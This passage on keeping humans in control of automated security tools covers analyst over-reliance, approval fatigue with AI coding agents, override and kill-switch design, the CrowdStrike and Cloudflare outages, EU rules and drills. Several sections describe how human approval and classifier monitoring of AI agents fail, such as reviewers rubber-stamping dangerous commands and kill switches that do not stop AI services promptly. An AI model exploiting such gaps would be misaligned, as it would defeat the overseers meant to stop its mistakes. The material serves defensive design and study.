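The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were already worried about over-reliance. Almost all rated it the highest of the five risks that the researchers presented, above hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. They mostly blamed human factors, such as time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that people trust a model in daily life, begin to use it at work, skip one review because that is easier, and then keep skipping them.

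These are opinions rather than measurements, and Bono's trial partly contradicts at least one of them. The interviewees thought inexperienced analysts were more likely to trust a model. In the trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than others did, probably because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their normal work. The trial result concerns accuracy rather than trust, so inexperienced analysts may still defer more to a model when the task is unfamiliar.

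The interviewees also disagreed about explanations. Many wanted a model to give its reasons and sources so they could check them, but one engineer pointed out that a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. Some wanted at least two people to approve important changes, but two reviewers who consult the same model may not be independent. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave security tasks to 21 master's students, 10 of whom had a language model. Those 10 did better on the easy tasks, but their answers were more alike.

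Banstola and colleagues recorded what analysts actually did with an AI agent's verdicts in the university SOC described earlier. Their counts for the 108 tickets give this breakdown:

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

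In all seven outright conflicts, the agent had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The agent was clearly wrong in only one, where the alert linked to a page about a piece of malware as background and the agent reported that malware as if it were on the student's or employee's machine. The other six were judgment calls, five of which depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against traffic that matched a known attack pattern.

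Banstola and colleagues think these results ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. That seems fair for "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts, which analysts often changed. But they accepted all 38 "harmless" verdicts. These may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. Nobody independently checked them, so the study cannot show whether analysts would have caught an attack the agent missed. The pattern is at least consistent with Bono's trial.

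The analysts were much more demanding about evidence. At first the agent reported its lookup results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could only write text, so it could not have invented the images. Analysts used the agent on 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four, though other improvements to the agent probably contributed to the increase. Screenshots let an analyst confirm in seconds that a reputation service rates an address as clean, but they do not show whether the agent has overlooked something.

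### Approval fatigue

Some systems require a person's permission before each risky action rather than a review afterwards. If the requests come too often, people stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Most recent measurements of this come from AI coding agents, which need approval before they run commands or change files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about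 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Letting either the classifier or a tester stop a command would therefore have reduced the share that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, so automation bias cannot explain their misses. Hiding the verdict keeps a reviewer's judgment independent, but it helps little if the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

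Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and might have been more careful at work. The company does not say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this comparison, so only the miss rates can be compared.

Developers report a similar habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did this. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help, since 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the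 others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Reviewers may also become less strict over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell.

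Reviewers came to approve more of the agents' code and comment on it less. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If it improved, reviewers had good reason to do so. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they kept approving requests because they were tired or under pressure to deliver, which suggests that approval doesn't always mean trust.

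The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything, including deleting files.

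Reviewers do reject requests when they have something they can judge. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without looking closely. A SOC could ask analysts to approve a whole containment plan that lists the affected machines and accounts, instead of a long series of separate commands.

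## Designing override and manual fallback

A reviewer who catches a mistake still has to be able to stop it. Suppose an automated response system wrongly decides that a hospital's booking server is infected and cuts it off from the network. To reverse that decision, a person has to get through five steps:

1. Notice that the server is offline, and that the security system disconnected it.
2. Understand the alert well enough to see that it was wrong.
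3. Have the authority to reconnect the server, or find someone who does.
4. Reach the control before serious harm is done.
5. Give a command that takes effect.

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the override works 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The last section covered reviewers' errors, which mostly affect the second step. The other steps depend more on how designers build the system and whom managers put in charge of it.

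### How much authority to give the person

Designers can choose between four arrangements, and a single system may use all of them for different actions.

- **Approval before action.** The system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree.
- **A veto period.** The system announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone objects.
- **Action with easy reversal.** The system acts at once, and a person can undo the action.
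- **A general stop.** One control halts all automated actions, or all actions of one kind.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto period give the same result if someone answers in time. If the only analyst on the night shift is busy, a system that needs approval lets an attack continue, while a system with a veto period may carry out a mistaken action. A veto period also requires reliable notifications, because an analyst who doesn't respond may agree with the action or may never have received the message.

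The choice between asking first and acting first depends on how often the system is right and how long each kind of harm lasts. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are correct, *t* the minutes a person takes to approve one, and *r* the minutes before someone undoes a wrong one. Acting first does less harm if

harm per minute of an attack / harm per minute of a wrong action > (1 − *q*)*r* / (*qt*)

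In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, about 15% of the alerts that a single model flags are attacks. Suppose the response is to isolate a computer, approval takes 20 minutes, and undoing a mistake takes 30. Isolating the computer before approval is better only if an attack does more than about eight times as much harm per minute as a wrongly isolated computer. With a two-of-three vote and independent errors, 58% of flagged alerts are attacks, and that threshold falls to about 1.1 times. More accurate detection or a faster way to undo mistakes can therefore justify giving the system more authority to act before approval.

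The formula assumes that the approver never makes a mistake and that reversing the action ends the harm. If a system deletes the only copy of a file, no one can undo the deletion, so *r* has no limit and the system should ask first. When an irreversible action seems urgent, a reversible action can often replace it. For example, a system can isolate a machine instead of wiping it, or suspend an account instead of deleting it.

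| | Can wait a few minutes | Cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Veto period (blocking an outside address that has been probing the network) | Act first (isolating one laptop that is encrypting files) |
| **Hard to undo** | Approval (wiping a machine) | Take a reversible step at once, then ask for approval |

A general stop is for a system that repeats a mistake faster than people can undo it. Designers have to decide what the stop does to actions already in effect. If it reconnects every isolated machine, it may let a real intruder back into the network, but if it leaves them all isolated, the hospital's booking server stays offline. A reasonable compromise is to block new actions, keep existing ones in place and give staff a list of them to work through.

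Most organisations seem to prefer human approval for dangerous actions. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Of the 19 who had AI agents in production, none let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article by a threat manager in the aerospace industry, argues that people who approve actions at machine speed end up approving them without real review. It proposes giving agents more authority in four stages, starting with an inventory of every agent and ending with agents that work independently with automatic kill switches. That approach bases authority on trust in the agent, but even a well-tested agent should probably need human approval before it wipes a server.

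### CrowdStrike and the machines that could not receive the fix

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how an override can fail at the last step. CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released an update to the sensor's detection rules that crashed Windows. It withdrew the update at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

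Those 78 minutes were enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. Withdrawing the update protected computers that connected later, but many that had already crashed kept crashing on every restart, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's recovery key.

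The number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. It also explains that the sensor's driver loads early during start-up to catch malware that runs before other programs. Loading early meant that a fault in the sensor could stop a computer before anyone could use it to make repairs.

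The faulty file contained pattern-matching rules and was unrelated to the sensor's AI models. The company had defined this type of rule as having 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because the tests and four earlier sets of rules accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new rules needed a specific value, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A separate program had checked the new rules before release, but it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The company's several layers of testing all missed the same error, much as two similar detectors can miss the same attack.

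CrowdStrike then made the sensor check how many inputs it has before reading one, corrected the number of inputs, and added tests that use a specific value for every input. It also began releasing new rules in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. Customers could already keep the sensor software one or two versions behind the latest, but that had not applied to the rules. Most of these changes make a bad update less likely to spread or to crash a machine, but do less to help a machine that has already crashed.

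### Cloudflare and the customers who could not log in

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file that lists the traits it should consider, and Cloudflare's systems produce a new file every few minutes.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the file to list many traits more than once. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. (Doubling 60 would not have reached 200. The company says that the number of rows more than doubled but does not give a total.)

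The company's timeline shows how long each step of the response took:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff bypass the faulty software for two other services, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the cause and work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | Staff stop production of new files and finish testing the old one |
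| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare noticed the problem in three minutes but took another two hours to find the cause. The permissions change had reached only part of the database, so good and bad files alternated at first, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down. Once staff had tested the old file, they installed it everywhere in six minutes.

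The main outage therefore lasted about three hours. A later Cloudflare plan gives two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match this timeline.

Many customers couldn't change their own settings because the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, the company's tool for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Customers who were already logged in could still use the dashboard. Others had trouble from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded it. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that its security systems also kept some of its own staff from the tools they needed to fix the fault.

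CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each had a fix that depended on something the fault had disabled. CrowdStrike's correction needed a working computer, and Cloudflare's customers needed a working bot check. A SOC can look for this problem in advance by listing everything an override requires, such as a login service, a network connection and a messaging system, and checking which the automation could disable.

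### Limiting how far a mistake can spread

Operators have more time to override an automated system if it can affect only a few machines at once. For example, a SOC might let its response system isolate up to ten computers an hour and require approval for more. Without the limit, a model that mistakes nightly backups for data theft could take every server offline in one night. With it, ten would go offline before the system had to request approval, and the request would alert someone to the mistake.

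A limit also slows the response to an attack that spreads quickly, so someone on each shift needs the authority to raise it. An intruder who knows the limit might use it up by triggering false alarms before the real attack. Separate limits for different parts of the network would make this harder.

Some systems should be off limits to automated responses. These include login servers, backups and the analysts' own computers, because people need them to reverse a mistake.

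Staged rollout applies a similar limit to updates. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, pausing each time to look for crashes or a surge in false alarms. If the July 2024 update had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, and staff had stopped it there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged rollout works only for faults that appear quickly. The update crashed computers almost at once, so even a short pause between stages would have been enough to catch the problem. But the mismatch behind the crash had been in the sensor since February, and staging the four earlier sets of rules would not have exposed it.

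Security teams also have a good reason to skip staged rollout, since attackers may exploit a weakness while an update waits. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It changed a security tool across its whole network at once, and 28% of the applications behind the network stopped working for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare now stages most changes to its own settings, as it already did for new software, and automatically reverses a change if problems appear.

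There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 of an automated security response causing a major outage by itself. The nearest parallel is a series of outages in November 2026 that disrupted Microsoft 365 email and US air travel. US officials attributed them to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, links some of them to IT teams hurrying to install patches for security flaws that AI had found. In Alspach's *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be* (2026), the head of the security company Sophos also blamed hasty preparations for AI-powered attacks, though this is an opinion rather than the finding of an investigation. In these accounts, people made the changes that went wrong, under time pressure that AI had increased.

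### Restoring the last good version

Cloudflare's staff ended the main outage by manually putting an older, good file into the distribution queue and restarting the software. They first stopped the automatic production of new files, because another bad file could otherwise have replaced the good one within minutes.

Cloudflare has since made this response automatic where possible. If its software can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, which the company calls "fail stale". CrowdStrike's customers might similarly have been helped if each computer had kept the previous rules and could return to them after a crash without contacting anyone.

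How well a system works with older data depends on how quickly that data goes out of date. A bot detector should work almost as well with a file from ten minutes ago as with the latest one. But a door system that uses yesterday's list of cancelled passes could let in an employee the company dismissed this morning.

Restoring an AI agent's software also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Faye points out that the agent may have changed records, transactions and other systems' work. In the theCUBE survey, 11 of the 25 leaders admitted they couldn't fully reconstruct what their agents had done across systems. A response system should therefore record each action and how to reverse it, in a log that the system can't alter.

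### Whether to fail open or closed

If no good version is available, the software has to either let everything through or block everything. In the shared example, harmless cases outnumber attacks 99 to 1, so blocking everything does less harm only if letting an attack through is more than 99 times as harmful as blocking a harmless case.

That calculation assumes attackers don't react. Attackers who can crash a detector can get past it whenever they like if it fails open, so a SOC should treat an unexplained failure as a possible attack. If the detector fails closed, they can shut down the service it protects.

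Cloudflare chose to let its bot detector fail open when no usable file is available, since most customers would rather let in some bots than have their website go down. Access, its product for controlling who can enter a company's internal applications, failed closed during the November outage. People who were already logged in could continue, but nobody whose login failed reached an application. Failing closed is usually safer for a login system, provided that the people who repair it have another way in.

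Websites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the bot detector gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores were unaffected. A failed detector should report that it has no verdict, so that rules don't treat the failure as a real score.

### Emergency accounts and separate channels

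An emergency account gives trusted staff extra access when the normal route is unavailable or too slow. Engineers often call this "break glass" access, after the glass covers on fire alarms. Before the November outage, only a handful of Cloudflare staff could use it, and it opened few of the company's tools. Cloudflare then created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 people. (The next section covers drills.)

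In a SOC, such an account should not depend on the usual login service, and the response system should not be able to lock it. These exceptions also make the account valuable to an intruder. The SOC can reduce that risk by keeping the password offline, alerting several people whenever someone uses the account, and changing the password after each use.

Emergency changes can also outlast the emergency. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected organisations, including who had approved emergency changes to their internet routing and whether anyone planned to undo them. If staff turned off a filter to keep a website running, the site might stay unprotected for months. Giving each emergency change an expiry time would prevent this.

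Warnings also need a separate channel. *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a hotel in Germany did not receive an emailed alert about chlorine during the November 2026 Microsoft 365 outage, and 15 guests were poisoned. A SOC could face the same problem if its response system isolates the email server and then emails the analysts. It would be safer to phone them from a printed list of numbers, using a line outside the company's network.

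### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human override a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
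- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements cover much of the override path, but Article 14 sets no time limit for an override to work and does not explicitly require the stop control to be independent of the system it stops. A product might have every control on the list and still lock its users out, as Cloudflare did.

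The article is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

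Many SOC tools will probably fall outside these rules. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers "safety components", and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a tool that watches an electricity grid's communication network and alerts security staff to intruders, which is not high-risk. A tool that detects anomalies in the grid's operation to support shutdown decisions is high-risk.

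The law is less clear about security tools that can act by themselves. The Commission's example only raises alerts and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. A tool that could disconnect that equipment might cut off power by mistake. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a recital helps to interpret the law but can't override it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that a system outside the infrastructure category may still be high-risk under the Act's other test, which concerns AI built into products.

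### Guidance for industrial control systems

More detailed advice exists for operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. The US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other partners issued joint guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The guidance is voluntary and covers all uses of AI in these systems, not only security.

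The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. It also advises them to set performance and safety thresholds below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. The SOC examples above mostly lack conventional automation as a fallback, but operators who stop trusting a water plant's AI may still have the simple controller that ran its pumps before.

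Some of the advice would also prevent the kind of dependence that made the two outages worse. Operators should ask whether a vendor's product can work without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and their contracts should let them turn off its AI features. Where possible, the control network should send data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to it. An AI system that only receives data can't lock operators out of their equipment, though it can still give bad advice.

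The guidance also recommends that operators define a known good state that they can restore from a backup, and that they log the AI's actions under its own identity. Their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails or is attacked.

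## Keeping manual operation usable

An emergency plan for working without the AI depends on people still being able to do the work it took over. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plants and aircraft, explained why they often can't. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures are rare and difficult, so operators face the hardest cases with the least practice. After months of only monitoring a plant, an operator who once adjusted it smoothly may overshoot the target and then struggle to tell a fault in the plant from a mistake in the correction.

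Operators also need to know the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An analyst who has to take over from a triage model at three in the morning gets no such preparation, and may not know which alerts the model had already linked or which machines it had isolated.

Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who use AI agents for tasks they haven't yet learned.

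### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before their centres introduced an AI tool that highlights growths. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

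The AI may not have caused the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients probably remained. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

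A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. For the six experienced doctors, the 95% interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate but does not rule out a smaller one.

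Timing may explain the difference. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. That would not help a SOC much, because analysts who lose their triage model midweek are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain a drop within three months. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou and Pedersen et al. both cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the image when the AI was on. If such habits carry over to unaided work, regular practice may not fully prevent the problem.

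*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that 2014 research by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual control to deteriorate too. The finding is worrying for SOCs because nearly all their work is diagnosis and decision-making.

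In *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026), staff at a commercial SOC described almost the opposite pattern, saying that analysts forget how to use particular tools but keep the ability to reason through an incident. The two accounts may be compatible. An analyst who moves to another SOC stops using the old tools but keeps investigating, whereas an analyst whose AI agent does the investigating may stop practising both tool use and reasoning.

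The evidence on whether security analysts lose their manual skills seems to consist only of opinions and forecasts. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the problem to people losing the ability to read a paper map, and predicted a generation of staff who could not work without language models. A university analyst refused to work tickets without an AI agent, but nobody tested how well that analyst worked unaided.

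### Why analysts cannot read everything

Even fully skilled analysts could not replace the model in the shared example. Reading all 10,000 daily alerts at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. When the model is working, analysts read only the 585 alerts it flags, which takes about 49 hours, or roughly six shifts.

A SOC with six analyst shifts a day can read 576 alerts when the model fails, less than 6% of the total. If the analysts pick alerts at random, they will see about six of the day's 100 attacks, compared with the 90 that the model flags when it is working. Doubling the staff would raise the number they see to about 12.

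Choosing the right alerts helps much more than adding people. Suppose the SOC has a set of fixed rules that runs independently of the model, catches 60% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. The rules would flag 555 alerts a day, which six shifts can just about handle, and 60 of those would be attacks. The rules would be a poor replacement for the model in normal times because they miss 40% of attacks, but in an emergency, analysts who read the flagged alerts would see about ten times as many attacks as they would by picking the same number of alerts at random.

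Loss of skill reduces this capacity further. If analysts who are out of practice need ten minutes per alert, they can read only 288 of the 555 and will see about 31 attacks. The system should store the unread alerts so that the model can check them once it is working again. The SOC will then find out about the intruders it missed, though some will have had a day to act.

### Deciding in advance what to drop

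Since the SOC can't do everything by hand, it needs to decide beforehand which parts of its service will continue. Consultants at EY use the term "minimum viable enterprise" in the *Global Cybersecurity Leadership Insights Study* (2026) for what an organisation should protect first. A plan for the hospital in the last section might look like this:

| Part of the service | During fallback |
|---|---|
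| Alerts from login servers, backups and patient records | Analysts read all of them |
| Alerts from office computers | Analysts read those that fixed rules rate as serious, and the system stores the rest |
| Medical devices that the SOC can no longer monitor | Staff disconnect their network from the internet but keep local connections |
| Remote access for outside contractors | Stops, except for a short list of people |
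| Routine reports and tuning of detection rules | Stop, and the staff who do this work read alerts |

The SOC can test such a plan on last month's alerts. If the first two rows would have produced 900 alerts a day and the analysts can read 576, the plan needs a shorter list or more staff.

Bainbridge's advice on shutting down industrial plants helps in choosing which systems to disconnect. She recommends stopping a process automatically when that is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it has to be kept stable, which takes more preparation. Similarly, the hospital can turn off its guest wireless network at once, but its doctors still need patient records during an incident, so analysts have to keep watching the records system.

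Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* also recommends deciding who may shut an AI system down, what the shutdown stops, and what evidence staff need before they restore its authority. Without an agreed test for that evidence, tired analysts may switch the model back on because the queue is long. A SOC could require the repaired model to classify a set of alerts with known answers, then run for a day without the power to act.

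### Drills with the automation off

Few organisations seem to rehearse any of this. SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026), in which two theCUBE Research analysts describe the firm's survey, reports that only four of the 25 organisations had run even a partial exercise for an incident involving AI or an AI agent. The sample is small, but the result fits the analysts' conclusion that organisations' confidence in recovery exceeds what they have tested.

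Most evidence that drills work comes from vendors. Dell's *Cyber Resilience Confidence vs. Capability Gap* reports that 61% of organisations that ran simulations at least monthly recovered successfully from real incidents, compared with 38% of those that ran them less often. Well-run organisations probably drill more and recover better, so the drills may explain only part of the gap.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that each full exercise raised teams' readiness scores by three to five percentage points, with the largest gains in the early rounds, according to data from SimSpace, a provider of simulated attacks. It also reports an improvement of 20% to 50% per event. Both figures can be true only for teams that start with scores of 25% or lower, where a five-point gain is an improvement of at least 20%. Because the scores come from exercises, the gains may partly reflect teams getting better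 at the exercises themselves.

None of these figures separates announced drills from unannounced ones. The argument for unannounced drills is that real faults give no warning, and staff who know the date can look up passwords and read the procedures the night before. A team that has never practised should probably start with an announced drill, so that it learns the steps before anyone tests its speed.

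Because switching off a security system is risky, a SOC can instead have analysts practice manual operation by hiding the model's verdicts from one shift while the model keeps running. A supervisor can watch for serious alerts that the analysts miss. Comparing the two sets of verdicts afterwards would also show which attacks the analysts catch without the model and which attacks both miss.

The drill should include handing work back to the automated system. Faye quotes Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research, who recalled in a broadcast discussion that companies might test switching to a backup system but not switching back. In a SOC, switching back involves giving the model the stored alerts, recording what analysts decided in the meantime, and checking that the system doesn't undo their decisions.

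### Manual shifts and scenario practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators evidently wanted the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

A SOC could have each analyst investigate ten alerts a week without the model, which would take about 50 minutes. The analyst should then see the model's verdict and, where possible, the confirmed answer, because Bainbridge argues that the knowledge needed for manual work develops only through use and feedback. The evidence for manual shifts is weak. The Polish doctors did plenty of unaided work and may still have got worse at it, but Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection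 rates held steady after AI was introduced.

Most alerts are harmless, so manual shifts give analysts little practice with real attacks. Scenario exercises can provide that practice. Hahn and colleagues staged two attacks on a small network of virtual machines and had 25 students investigate them without any security tools. The students received a short description of the incident, a network diagram, and lists of employees and their access rights. They had to ask for any log they wanted to see, and in the first scenario they also had to tell a researcher why they wanted it. The students enjoyed the exercise and thought it would help their careers, but their opinions don't show whether such exercises would preserve the skills of working analysts.

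An exercise that rehearses only known attacks could teach analysts to recognise just those attacks. Bainbridge recommends training in general strategies because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

### Planted cases, override tests and written procedures

The planted attacks used to check reviewers can also measure how well analysts work without the model. Bainbridge warns against making the automation fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because operators will stop trusting it. A SOC can avoid this by planting simulated attacks among the alerts without changing the model's verdicts. It needs a fair number of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If analysts catch eight of ten, the true rate could be from 44% to 97%, while catching 80 of 100 narrows that range to 71% to 87%.

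Override controls need tests of their own. In the Cloud Security Alliance's article, several heads of security say that when they tested a kill switch, some AI services did not stop at once, and staff had to isolate them in several steps. These are anecdotes, but a team could easily miss such a fault until it needed the switch. A simple test is to have the system run harmless actions on spare machines, tell whoever is on duty to stop it, and measure the time until the last action ends. The night shift should take this test too, since it usually has fewer people with the authority to act.

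Written procedures have somewhat better support. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes several studies agreeing that a clear investigation structure makes analysts more consistent. But earlier research cited by Thurner and colleagues found that many such procedures were too vague, especially for less experienced staff. A good way to find the gaps is to give the procedure to a junior analyst during a drill and note where they have to ask for help.

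Procedures can't cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when no instruction applies. The offline copy should therefore include the background an analyst needs to improvise, such as the network diagram and access lists that Hahn and colleagues gave their students. Paper copies go out of date, so each needs a date and someone responsible for replacing it.

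Emergency accounts can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a password expires or the only person who knows it leaves. Scheduled password changes can introduce mistakes, so staff should finish each one by logging in with the new password, without using the normal login service. This advice is based on common sense rather than studies.

### Measuring readiness

A team can track whether its fallback is getting better or worse with a few numbers:

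| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time from fault to human control | From the start of the fault until a person has stopped the faulty system and begun the reduced service |
| Manual speed | Alerts per analyst per hour with the model's verdicts hidden |
| Manual miss rate | Share of planted attacks that analysts miss without the model |
| Recent practice | Share of analysts who have worked without the model in the past three months |
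| Emergency access | Share of test logins that work at the first attempt |
| Drills completed | Drills that staff finished, including the return to normal, divided by drills planned |

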